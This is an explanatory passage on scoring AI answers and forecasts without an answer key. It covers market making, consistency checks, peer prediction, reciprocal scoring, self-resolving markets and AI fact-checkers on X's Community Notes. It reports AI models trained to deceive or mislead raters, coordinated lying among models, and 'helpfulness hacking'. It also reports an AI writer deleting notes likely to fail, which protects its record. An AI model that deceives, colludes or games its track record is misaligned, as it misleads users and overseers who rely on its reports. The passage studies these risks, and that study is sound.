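*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a version that doesn't have to wait for any event. One model predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model then gives an argument meant to move the person as far as possible from that prediction. The first model updates its prediction to account for the argument, and the process repeats.

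Suppose the question is whether a rise in the minimum wage reduced employment, and the predictor expects the person to end up 80 per cent sure that it did. The arguer points out that the main study compared regions with different industries, and the person falls to 50 per cent. The predictor was off by 30 points, and training teaches it to allow for such objections before anyone raises them. The arguer might then cite a better study that moves the person to 65 per cent. Ideally, the prediction settles when no further argument would change the person's mind.

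A confident prediction that ignores a good objection gives the arguer a chance to gain, much as Ann's price gave Bob one. Unlike a debater, the arguer has no fixed side. If it misleads the person in one round and the predictor adjusts to the person's new belief, the arguer can gain in the next round by exposing its own deception.

The predictor is scored against the person's final belief, which is available even if the truth never will be. This is the proposal's main attraction for fields with weak feedback. Its main weakness is that rhetoric could sway this person, as it can sway debate judges. If a false argument convinces the person and no rebuttal the arguer can find would change their mind, training rewards the predictor for predicting the false belief.

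Researchers have tested the proposal far less than debate. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to teams of language models, which trade claims while an automated market maker posts the prices. One intended advantage is that a model trained to care only about its next trade would have less reason to scheme over the long term. But trading among models gives only indirect evidence about a procedure that depends on a person's final judgement. The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, lists only three posts on its page *Market making (AI safety technique)*, including Hubinger's own.

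### Forecasts that contradict each other

Some forecasting errors show up before any event, because a set of probabilities can be impossible. Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, set out conditions that related forecasts must meet. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1. Two wordings of the same question must get the same answer. If one event guarantees another, the first can't be more likely than the second. And for any two events P and Q:

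F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q)

Suppose a model gives country A a 30 per cent chance of having nuclear weapons by 2060 and country B a 20 per cent chance. It also gives a 10 per cent chance that both will have them and a 55 per cent chance that at least one will. The first two forecasts add up to 50 per cent and the last two to 65 per cent. The two sums should be equal, so we can tell before 2060 that at least one of the four forecasts is wrong.

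If the model traded $1 contracts at these prices, someone could buy its contracts on A and on B for a total of 50 cents and sell it the other two for a total of 65 cents. The payouts would cancel out whatever happened, leaving a 15-cent profit. The check therefore penalises incoherence as a market does, but without needing to know the outcome.

Lowering the 55 per cent to 40 per cent would remove the contradiction, but so would changing the answers to 3, 2, 1 and 4 per cent, and the two sets can't both be right. A model that answers 50 per cent to every question meets all four conditions but gives the user no information. A model can also pass the checks by giving 99 per cent for a false claim and 1 per cent for its denial. Training on consistency alone could therefore make a model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

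### From months to decades

Nobody has shown that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. Afifi and colleagues' forecasts were for 7 to 90 days ahead, and the live contests also depend on questions that are settled soon enough to score. Researchers can't easily use old questions to test long-range skill, because a model's training text already includes the outcomes of the past thirty years. If they wait thirty years for new questions to be settled, the model they tested will be obsolete.

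Some evidence suggests that the benefits of training on forecasts transfer to other kinds of claim. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on forecasting questions also reduced its false answers on SimpleQA. But SimpleQA's answers are already settled, so the result is only weak evidence that the training improves claims about distant events.

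The Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Many long-range policy questions take this form. The finding was about a year old when Alexander (2026) surveyed the field in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought that models still trailed the best superforecasters.

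Alexander also notes that leading human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. For example, in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. One such miss could be chance, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to explain that way. They suggest that forecasters who are well calibrated on ordinary questions may be less so when the world changes quickly.

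The institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to study cause and effect. Researchers can replay a saved game with one decision changed and see what difference it makes, whereas a government can't rerun thirty years without its policy. Predictions about the game can therefore be checked, but it isn't yet known whether models that predict the effects of decisions there can do the same for real economies.

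## Peer prediction: scoring answers against other answers

A government choosing between policies can't wait thirty years to learn which of its advisers was right, but it can compare their answers now. Peer prediction scores each answer by how much it helps predict other respondents' answers, so it doesn't require an answer key. The respondents answer separately, unlike the panels of models that discussed their verdicts until they agreed.

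### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest way to score answers against each other is to pay people when their answers match. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) explain in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* why this discourages honesty. Someone with an unusual opinion expects others to disagree with her, so she earns more by hiding it.

Their example is about product reviews, but the same numbers work for referees at a journal. Suppose half of the studies the journal receives are sound. A referee finds a sound study convincing 85 per cent of the time and an unsound one convincing 45 per cent of the time. Ann and Bob read the same study separately, and Ann finds it unconvincing.

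Ann's reaction lowers the chance that the study is sound from 50 to about 21 per cent. The study still has a 54 per cent chance of convincing Bob, because referees approve so many unsound studies. If the journal paid Ann for agreeing with Bob, she would do best to say that the study had convinced her.

Under peer prediction, the journal turns Ann's report into a forecast of Bob's. It calculates that Bob has a 54 per cent chance of approving if the study did not convince Ann, and a 71 per cent chance if it did. Ann's score is the natural logarithm of the forecast probability of Bob's actual report. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

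| Ann's report | Forecast that Bob approves | Score if Bob approves | Score if Bob objects | Average for Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not convinced (true) | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| Convinced (false) | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

Ann does better on average by telling the truth, even though Bob will probably disagree with her. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which means each referee does best by being honest if the other is honest too.

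The journal needs to know how often referees approve of sound and unsound studies, which Miller and colleagues would estimate from past ratings. The method can also fail if Ann knows something extra about Bob, such as that he admires the study's author, because she may then improve her score by reporting what she expects him to think. Miller and colleagues accept that no scoring rule can isolate her own opinion in that case. Lerner and Tetlock saw the same danger in their review of accountability experiments, where people judged best when they didn't know their audience's views.

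The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed another method, Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. It doesn't require the organiser to know how opinions usually vary. Respondents give their own answer and also predict what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it proves more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. Suppose every respondent predicts that 20 per cent will call a study flawed, but 30 per cent do. Those who called it flawed score ln(0.30 / 0.20), or about 0.41, while those who called it sound score ln(0.70 / 0.80), or about −0.13. Respondents also receive a second score for how accurately they predicted the shares.

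The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who considers the study flawed will usually give a higher estimate than others do of how many people share that view, so she expects her honest answer to be surprisingly common. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 finding by Frank and colleagues that the method made answers to online surveys more honest.

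### A small model scores larger ones

These methods work for short answers that an organiser can count. A long written argument may be unique, so nobody can count how often it occurs together with another. A language model can instead estimate how likely the two are to occur together, because it assigns a probability to any text.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use this ability to compare answers from several models. In each round, one model is the source, whose answer they are scoring, and another is the target. A third model, the expert, tries to predict the target's answer, first without seeing the source's answer and then after reading it. The source's score is:

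log Pr(target's answer given the source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

Suppose the expert first gives the target's answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 200 after reading the source's answer. The source scores ln 5, or about 1.61. If the source's answer had misled the expert and lowered the probability to 1 in 2,000, the source would have scored about −0.69. Each model serves as the source for every other model, and its final score is the average.

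The expert also sees three earlier questions with answers from both the source and the target, so it can learn how the source's answers relate to the target's. It doesn't have to know which answer is right. Qiu and colleagues expect a well-informed source to help more than a poorly informed one, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

They prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share prior beliefs about how their answers are likely to vary together. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. In an honest equilibrium, the average score equals the mutual information between two answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Altering the answers by some rule can't increase that information, so it can't raise the average score.

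This result addresses a long-standing weakness of peer prediction, the uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone gives the same answer whatever they believe. If every model always answers "yes", the expert assigns probability 1 to the target's answer even before it reads the source's, so each source scores log 1 − log 1 = 0.

However, other equilibria can still score as well as honesty. If every model swapped "true" and "false", and the expert knew this, each answer would reveal as much about the others as before and earn the same score. The score rewards information about other answers, whether or not it is also information about the world.

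Models trained on different data are unlikely to share the same prior beliefs. A second theorem relaxes the assumption that they do, if the pools of participants and experts are large and varied, their beliefs are drawn from the same population, and those beliefs differ only by a limited amount. With high probability, no model can then gain more than a small amount by being the only one to lie, because a lie that exploits one expert's beliefs is unlikely to work on a crowd of experts.

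### Recovering accuracy without the answer key

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions in 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. The questions came from existing tests with answer keys, but the researchers used the keys only to measure the results, not for scoring or training.

Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, was first trained on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. It was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of Llama's size. Llama recovered most of its lost accuracy and did better than models trained on direct verdicts from either SmolLM or a judge with 7 billion parameters.

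The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model that nobody had taught to deceive. The scores could therefore undo learned dishonesty, but there is little sign that they reduce mistakes unrelated to deception. The second theorem also does little to explain the recovery, because it concerns large, varied pools and the participants here were four copies of one model with a single expert.

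Another set of tests measured whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. An ordinary model judge did worse than chance at identifying honest answers when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally worked better as the size gap widened.

Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how much the expert depends on the source. A capable expert can work out much of the target's answer without the source, so an honest answer from the source helps a weak expert more, and a misleading one does it more damage.

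The pattern was less regular between two copies of a model, one honest and one told to deceive. The honest copy scored higher on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on which models served as expert and participants. The highest figure came from an expert several times larger than the participants, which doesn't fit the explanation about weak experts. The scores may therefore help compare models over thousands of questions, but they are a poor reason to accept any one answer.

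In most of these tests, the researchers had told the deceptive models to write false but convincing answers. They found the same general trend with a model from Wen and colleagues' experiment, which had learned to mislead people through training on their approval. This suggests that the results don't depend entirely on telling models to lie.

Performance varied much more by subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. The method did best in subjects where answer keys are easiest to write. A substitute for an answer key would be most useful in fields with weak feedback, and disputed questions in the humanities are closer to those fields.

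Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy and honesty but not stated confidence. The expert reads the whole answer, including any words such as "certainly", but the score doesn't compare that certainty with how often the model is right. So the experiments can't show whether peer prediction discourages confident errors in particular.

### Models that lie or err together

The theorems cover a model that lies alone, but several models may lie at once. In groups of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher than deceptive ones when only one of the four was deceptive, but lower when two or three were.

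The method worked better with a much smaller expert, though the results were mixed when three of the four models lied. In that experiment, a deceptive model would still generally have gained by switching to honesty while the others kept lying. This incentive is a useful defence against models that lie independently. The deceptive models received the same instruction to deceive but did not agree on a strategy, whereas colluding models could coordinate their false answers and switch together. Qiu and colleagues regard guarantees against collusion as an open problem.

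Miller and colleagues suggest some safeguards for use with human raters. An organiser can randomly choose whom to compare after everyone has reported, look for suspicious patterns, and ask an outside expert to check some of the ratings. Using an expert means relying again on a partial answer key, which may not exist in a field with weak feedback.

Respondents can also err together without colluding. Suppose referees judge each study by its authors' fame to save time. Their verdicts would predict one another well, perhaps better than careful opinions would, even if no referee had read the study.

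Language models seem especially prone to this, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found substantial agreement between pairs of models even when both were wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no direct link.

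The problem persists in newer work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

Sometimes no model in a group knows the answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions, from a test of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. If the models had been guessing at random among each question's nine wrong options, about 23 per cent of them should have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23 to 100 per cent.

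Peer prediction can penalise the right answer when most models share a misconception. Suppose the expert initially gives the target's wrong answer a probability of 60 per cent. If the expert then reads a source that repeats the mistake, the probability rises to 85 per cent and that source scores about 0.35. If it instead reads the only accurate source, the probability falls to 30 per cent and that source scores about −0.69.

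Qiu and colleagues checked whether their method simply rewards resemblance to the majority by repeating the tests with participants from different model families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. The general trends remained, so resemblance alone doesn't explain the results. They also argue that peer prediction can distinguish between two models that disagree, where a majority vote would be tied.

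These replies don't solve the problem of shared misconceptions. The tests compared honest models with deceptive ones, so an error that all the honest models made would still count as honest. The theorems define honesty as reporting one's own answer, whether or not it is true. A well-informed source might avoid the penalty by explaining the mistake that others are likely to make, but a source that gives only the right answer doesn't help the expert in this way.

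### Forecasting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring is meant to avoid shared errors through careful choice of respondents. Karger and colleagues recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into separate teams. Each forecaster's prize depends on how close her forecast is to the other team's median. They designed the method for questions that no event will settle, such as how many lives a policy would save.

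This rewards agreement, so it can lead to the problem that Miller and colleagues described. Karger and colleagues illustrate another danger with three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They can answer zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. If they win the prize only when all three answers match, any of these answers is an equilibrium. But if two of them know that the third always does the careful modelling, and expect to reach the same answer by doing it too, the only equilibrium is 500 million.

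Large teams can also make forecasters less tempted to ignore unusual evidence. Suppose a forecaster finds an obscure article that each member of the other team has a 10 per cent chance of finding. If that team has 50 people, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. She therefore has good reason to use it, though one person finding it may not change the team's median.

The researchers tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast ten short-term outcomes such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first competed for accuracy prizes, the second competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third knew that the organisers would draw the winners by lot. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for accuracy prizes, −0.52 for reciprocal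 scoring and −0.34 for the lottery. On a second measure, which covered each forecaster's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than accuracy prizes (−0.51 against −0.61) but still better than the lottery.

This is encouraging, but the superforecasters' prizes depended on what happened, so the reciprocal group was trying to match forecasts from people who still had an incentive to be accurate. The experiment can't show how well the method works when nobody's reward depends on events.

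A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 with and without various policies. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies in a similar order (a correlation of 0.83 for 2020).

The forecasters' agreement was a poor guide to their accuracy on the death toll. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths. The reported toll was about 379,000, close to the level they thought had a one in four chance of being exceeded. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 by late September.

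Nobody can score the policy estimates directly. Some later studies found that banning large gatherings did relatively little, as the teams had expected. But the teams also expected a three-week stay-at-home order to save more lives than any other single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues note that the policies in those studies were often less strict.

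Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still propose reciprocal scoring for long-range threats to humanity, where forecasts may otherwise go unscored.

### A market settled by its last forecast

A self-resolving market also compares forecasts with one another, but lets each forecaster learn from the earlier ones. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a version in which people arrive one at a time, see all previous forecasts and state a probability. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the final forecast takes the place of the real outcome.

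A forecaster who changes the probability from an old value to a new one receives:

b × [r × ln(new / old) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − new) / (1 − old))]

This is Hanson's market rule, with b again setting the stakes. The payment is averaged as though the event had probability r, the final forecast. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

In the earlier market on whether a law will pass, Ann raised the probability from 50 to 90 per cent and Bob lowered it to 60. With b at $100 and a final forecast of 62 per cent, Ann loses $24.72 and Bob gains $27.54. The market therefore penalises Ann's overconfidence before anyone knows whether the law will pass. Qiu and colleagues' scores can't do this, because their participants don't have to state a probability.

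The final forecast is a reasonable substitute for the truth if the person making it has learned from everyone before her. But Ann might try to influence it with a false report. If her report makes the final forecast more extreme, she could score well, because confident forecasts that roughly agree can score higher than uncertain ones that agree exactly. Hiding Ann's report from the final forecaster doesn't solve the problem, because Ann would then gain by moving her own forecast towards what people believed at the start.

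Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by having enough other people forecast between Ann's report and the market's close. Each adds new information, and together they make the effect of a false report negligible. The researchers prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium. Nobody knows in advance when the market will close, so even the last forecaster has a reason to forecast carefully.

The proof assumes that everyone is rational and starts from the same beliefs, and that each forecaster has a minimum amount of information. It also assumes that, given the truth, each forecaster's information is independent of the others'. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classes the design as a form of peer prediction and expresses more doubt about ordinary markets that pay traders according to the final price, because nothing ties that price to the truth. Srinivasan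 and colleagues analyse their design mathematically but do not test it on people or models.

Independence would be hard to achieve with language models. If a hundred models have learned the same false claim from the same texts, the later models will repeat the earlier ones' error instead of correcting it. The last model will confirm the claim, and the market will reward the first models for moving the forecast towards it.

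## AI fact-checkers on X's Community Notes

A low peer prediction score has no effect on a model unless somebody acts on it. On the social network X, the ratings an AI system receives determine how much it may write. X's Community Notes programme lets volunteers propose short, sourced corrections to misleading posts, and shows a correction to everyone only if enough other volunteers find it helpful. Since September 2025, developers have also been able to run AI writers, which can propose notes but cannot rate them.

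Each AI writer has a fixed pseudonym, such as Zesty Walnut Grackle, and X publishes data on the notes and their ratings. A writer that does badly loses most of its ability to propose notes. This is a real consequence that depends on the writer's record, though philosophers may doubt that it harms the model.

### Why opponents have to agree

Volunteers rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which X counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. A simple average would let the larger political camp decide, so X uses a "bridging" algorithm that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its main formula:

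predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is this rater's generosity. The values f_u and f_n, which the algorithm infers from past ratings, place the rater and the note on a scale that roughly matches left and right, so their product is high when a note suits the rater's side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal to raters of any side, and X uses it as the helpfulness score. A note must normally score at least 0.40 to appear (Laprevotte, *Needs More Ratings*, 2026).

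Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate a note, and the algorithm would predict a rating of 0.4 from each of them. If all 100 call the note helpful, every rating is 0.6 above the prediction and i_n is about 0.6. If only the 80 left-leaning raters call it helpful, their ratings are 0.6 above the prediction and the other 20 are 0.4 below. The algorithm can attribute 0.5 of the difference in each direction to the note's politics, which leaves an i_n of about 0.1, so the note fails even though 80 per cent of raters called it helpful.

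The algorithm also lowers the score of a note with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that every note in effect starts with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note whose ratings average 0.6 above expectation therefore needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40. Notes that are neither approved nor rejected stay in a queue called "Needs More Ratings".

### What a good record buys

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for AI writers. Miller, Baxter and their colleagues all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are evaluating a system they run.

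A new AI writer must pass three checks on its 50 latest trial notes before raters see its notes. At least 95 per cent of the trial notes must have links that open, and at least 98 per cent must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. For the third check, a model predicts how helpful people will find each note, based on whether the note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30 per cent of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of notes that X has shown, and no more than 30 per cent may score below the bottom twentieth. None of these checks shows that a note is true or that the linked page supports it.

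By the time of the study, 65 accounts had begun this process and 32 had submitted notes to raters. Of the other 33, 13 never wrote 50 trial notes, 15 passed but submitted nothing further, and only five failed the check on predicted helpfulness. The entry rules therefore turn away few writers, so accountability has to come mostly from an account's later record.

That record is the hit rate:

hit rate = (H − U) / (H + U + N)

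H is the number of recent notes rated helpful, U the number rated unhelpful and N the number still undecided. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, 15 per cent allows 200, and 20 per cent allows the maximum of 500.

Suppose a writer has 100 recent notes, of which 16 are helpful, 4 unhelpful and 80 undecided. Its hit rate is 12 per cent. Between 10 and 15 per cent, each percentage point adds 30 notes to the daily quota, so the writer may submit 110 a day. If raters then reject three of the undecided notes, the hit rate falls to 9 per cent and the quota to 43. A run of rejections can lower the quota further, to five notes a day if raters rejected three of the last five notes that reached a verdict, and to two if they rejected eight of the last ten.

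A good record also gives the writer access to more posts. Every writer can see a feed of about 430 posts a day that several users have asked someone to check. The largest feed has about 24,000, and a writer needs at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones in the past 90 days to use it.

These rules hold AI writers to a higher standard than people. Among human notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4 per cent are helpful and 9.0 per cent unhelpful, which gives a hit rate (helpful minus unhelpful) of 1.4 per cent. An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day.

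The formula also gives a writer a reason to stay silent when unsure. To keep a hit rate of 20 per cent, it should submit only notes that are at least 20 percentage points more likely to be approved than rejected. This resembles the negative marking that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, but the writer has to be sure that raters will approve the note, which isn't the same as being sure of the facts.

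X's own Community Writer is by far the largest AI writer. In four weeks of June 2026, it wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of the notes shown, though its notes received only 22 per cent of the ratings. It follows the same quota rules and has the same access to posts as other AI writers, and its code is public. However, it uses a version of X's Grok model trained on Community Notes data, and X's terms forbid developers to train a foundation or frontier model on X's content.

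### Deleting notes before they fail

The Community Writer checks the ratings on its notes every minute and deletes notes that a model predicts will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This spares volunteers from rating notes that are likely to fail, but it also protects the writer's record. Miller and colleagues state that deleted notes still count in the denominator of the hit rate. However, a deleted note isn't subtracted from the numerator, as a rejected note would be.

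The exact effect is unclear because the system uses the higher of two hit rates, one over the last 100 notes and one over the last 14 days. The 14-day rate leaves out notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings. Miller and colleagues don't say whether it also leaves out a note that the writer deleted after three or four ratings.

Suppose a writer has 100 recent notes, of which 16 are helpful, 74 are undecided with at least 10 ratings each, and 10 are heading for rejection.

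| What happens to the ten weak notes | Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|---|
| Raters reject them | 6% | 22 |
| The writer deletes them and they count in the total | 16% | 260 |
| The writer deletes them and they drop out of the total | 17.8% | 366 |

On either reading, deletion removes most of the penalty. This may be reasonable, since a colleague who withdraws a bad claim as soon as anyone objects deserves some credit. But only writers with a strong record can see their ratings as they arrive, which helps them protect that record by deleting poorly rated notes. When Miller and colleagues compare writers, they count deleted notes as low quality, which is fairer than counting only rejected notes.

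### Why two studies disagree about display rates

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters.

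In June 2026 a think tank published a broader comparison, the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. It covered 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts and about 392,000 human notes, all written between September 2025 and March 2026. The two studies point in opposite directions on how often X showed the notes:

| Study | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
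| R Street Institute, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |

The human rate changes more, mainly because of which posts were included. People can write a note on any post, including those hardly anyone sees, and notes on those posts seldom get enough ratings to appear. AI writers receive only posts that users have already questioned, where a note is more likely to be wanted. The R Street Institute counted all human notes, while Li and Bakker counted only those on posts that their AI writer had also covered, which removed the AI's advantage.

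AI notes were also at a disadvantage because the scoring algorithm marks down notes with few ratings. They received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes. On posts with both human and AI notes, the human note came first 66 per cent of the time, because the AI writer had to wait for users to flag the post. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher than human notes (0.21 against 0.18).

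The R Street Institute also found that, among notes that had reached a verdict, raters judged 88.8 per cent of the AI notes helpful, against 68.5 per cent of the human ones. Only about a fifth of the AI notes and an eighth of the human notes had reached a verdict, so these figures describe a small and possibly unusual share. If AI writers were already deleting weak notes, the figures would also leave out some of their failures.

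Li and Bakker's figures allow the same calculation for AI and human notes on the same posts. Among notes with a verdict, about 92 per cent of the AI notes were rated helpful, compared with about 81 per cent of the human notes. This gap is roughly half as large as the R Street Institute's, which suggests that the choice of posts explains part of the gap the institute found.

AI writers also vary widely. Two of the 24 accounts had success rates of 32 and 46 per cent, below the average person's, so a separate record for each writer is more useful than a general judgement about AI. Li and Bakker tested only their own writer, and refer to Gong and Wu's *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes* (May 2026) for a description of all the AI writers.

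### Approval as a substitute for truth

Neither comparison had professional fact-checkers verify the notes, but Li and Bakker examined the reasons raters gave. Among ratings that found some fault, 24.0 per cent called the AI note incorrect and 22.6 per cent called the human note incorrect, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI notes did better on source quality and neutral language. A website that grades news outlets also rated the AI writer's sources as somewhat more credible, though a note can misreport a good source.

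Raters more often complained that an AI note wasn't needed (37 versus 26 per cent of critical ratings). The R Street Institute describes one note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke.

The professional audit that Miller and colleagues cite found 97 per cent of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it dates from 2024, before AI writers joined. For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers. Many wanted a person to review AI notes before publication. They worried about invented sources and fluent but misleading text, based on their experience with similar tools rather than a check of a sample of these notes.

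*Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of about 1,200 notes on health, found that people rating notes for helpfulness often mistake a fluent style for factual accuracy.

One early mistake shows that an AI writer may face few consequences for a confident error. In October 2025, the AI writer Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly dated a new MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that X never showed the note publicly, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. The AI writer eventually posted a correction.

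In November, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) still ranked the bot first, with 174 helpful notes out of 1,143. If raters left the false note undecided, it counted against the writer no more than an accurate note that nobody had time to rate. Even a rejection would have counted as only one failure, regardless of how confident the note was or how widely the screenshots had spread.

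The timing of the record is a larger problem where feedback is weak. Laprevotte explains that X permanently locks a note's status two weeks after someone writes it, so if a note about a new law's effects proves false a year later, the writer's hit rate will not change. By then the note will also have dropped out of the 14-day calculation, and probably out of the last 100 notes.

Requiring agreement between raters who usually disagree offers some protection. A claim that appeals only to one side will probably fail, even if that side has more raters. But the algorithm can't detect a misconception that both sides share, and it can block a true claim that one side dislikes. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished.

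An AI writer that specialises in such subjects could therefore lose quota for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan describes an AI writer he built to check claims about US politics, and expects it to get a low helpfulness rating. A developer who wants a high hit rate would do better to choose easier subjects.

How well an AI writer performs compared with human writers also depends on the subject. In Li and Bakker's experiment, the AI writer's advantage was greatest on health, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where authoritative sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where there may be no published source and the writer lacked tools for detecting fakes. The R Street Institute found AI notes ahead of human notes on every subject, including war and politics, but it did not compare AI and human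 notes on the same posts.

### Who responds to a bad record

The developer bears the loss of quota and so has a reason to change the writer. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Young describes filtering out poor notes after an early version produced too many. The Community Writer has a more direct mechanism, a filter that compares each draft with the writer's 100 most recent successes and 100 most recent failures and rejects drafts that repeat an identifiable mistake. Raters' objections can therefore change the writer's submissions within days, whereas court fines have had less effect on the models that invent legal cases.

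This makes the writer better at whatever raters reward. Li and colleagues, who include members of the Community Notes team, warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which models learn to write persuasive notes that aren't accurate. Other training on approval carries the same risk. It may be smaller here because a note has to persuade raters from opposing camps, who can open its links. But the research skills that help a model find good evidence could also help it build a convincing case for a false claim.

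Because of the pseudonyms, developers also have less at stake than scientists do. Some developers, such as Young and Mahadevan, have linked their names to their writers, but the R Street Institute notes that most operators are unknown. Miller and colleagues add that one developer may run several accounts and change the model behind any of them. The hit rate covers only recent notes, so it should soon fall if a developer switches an account to a worse model. It offers less protection against a developer who abandons a failed account and starts again, although each account needs a verified email address and phone number.

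### More notes than people can rate

AI writers wrote 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026, while human output stayed fairly stable, according to the R Street Institute. The news site Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May. More notes do not automatically bring more volunteers willing to rate them.

Many notes already go unjudged. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that met every other main condition for publication. About a third would have passed with more ratings like those they already had. Among those at least 180 days old, 69 per cent had received no ratings from established raters after their third day.

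De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied notes that an AI system drafts and volunteers revise. Revision made the notes more helpful, but only 1.8 per cent reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 per cent of notes by AI writers and 9.0 per cent of human notes. A shortage of ratings was a major cause. Each revision counts as a new note, which may spread the available ratings more thinly.

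The R Street Institute suggests sending raters first to notes by writers with good records. It estimates that rating 7,040 neglected AI notes would add about 6,193 helpful ones. The estimate assumes that neglected notes are as good as the ones people chose to rate, which may be too generous. Prioritizing writers with good records would also make it harder for new writers to build one.

Laprevotte proposes using fewer ratings per note. His rule publishes a note if its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the support for several notes that X has already published. In a test on past data, the rule added 35,945 notes, and a broad sample of raters found them about as helpful as notes that only X's algorithm had selected. The rule makes better use of raters' approval, but it can repeat earlier mistakes, because the notes it uses as precedents did not have to be true to be published.

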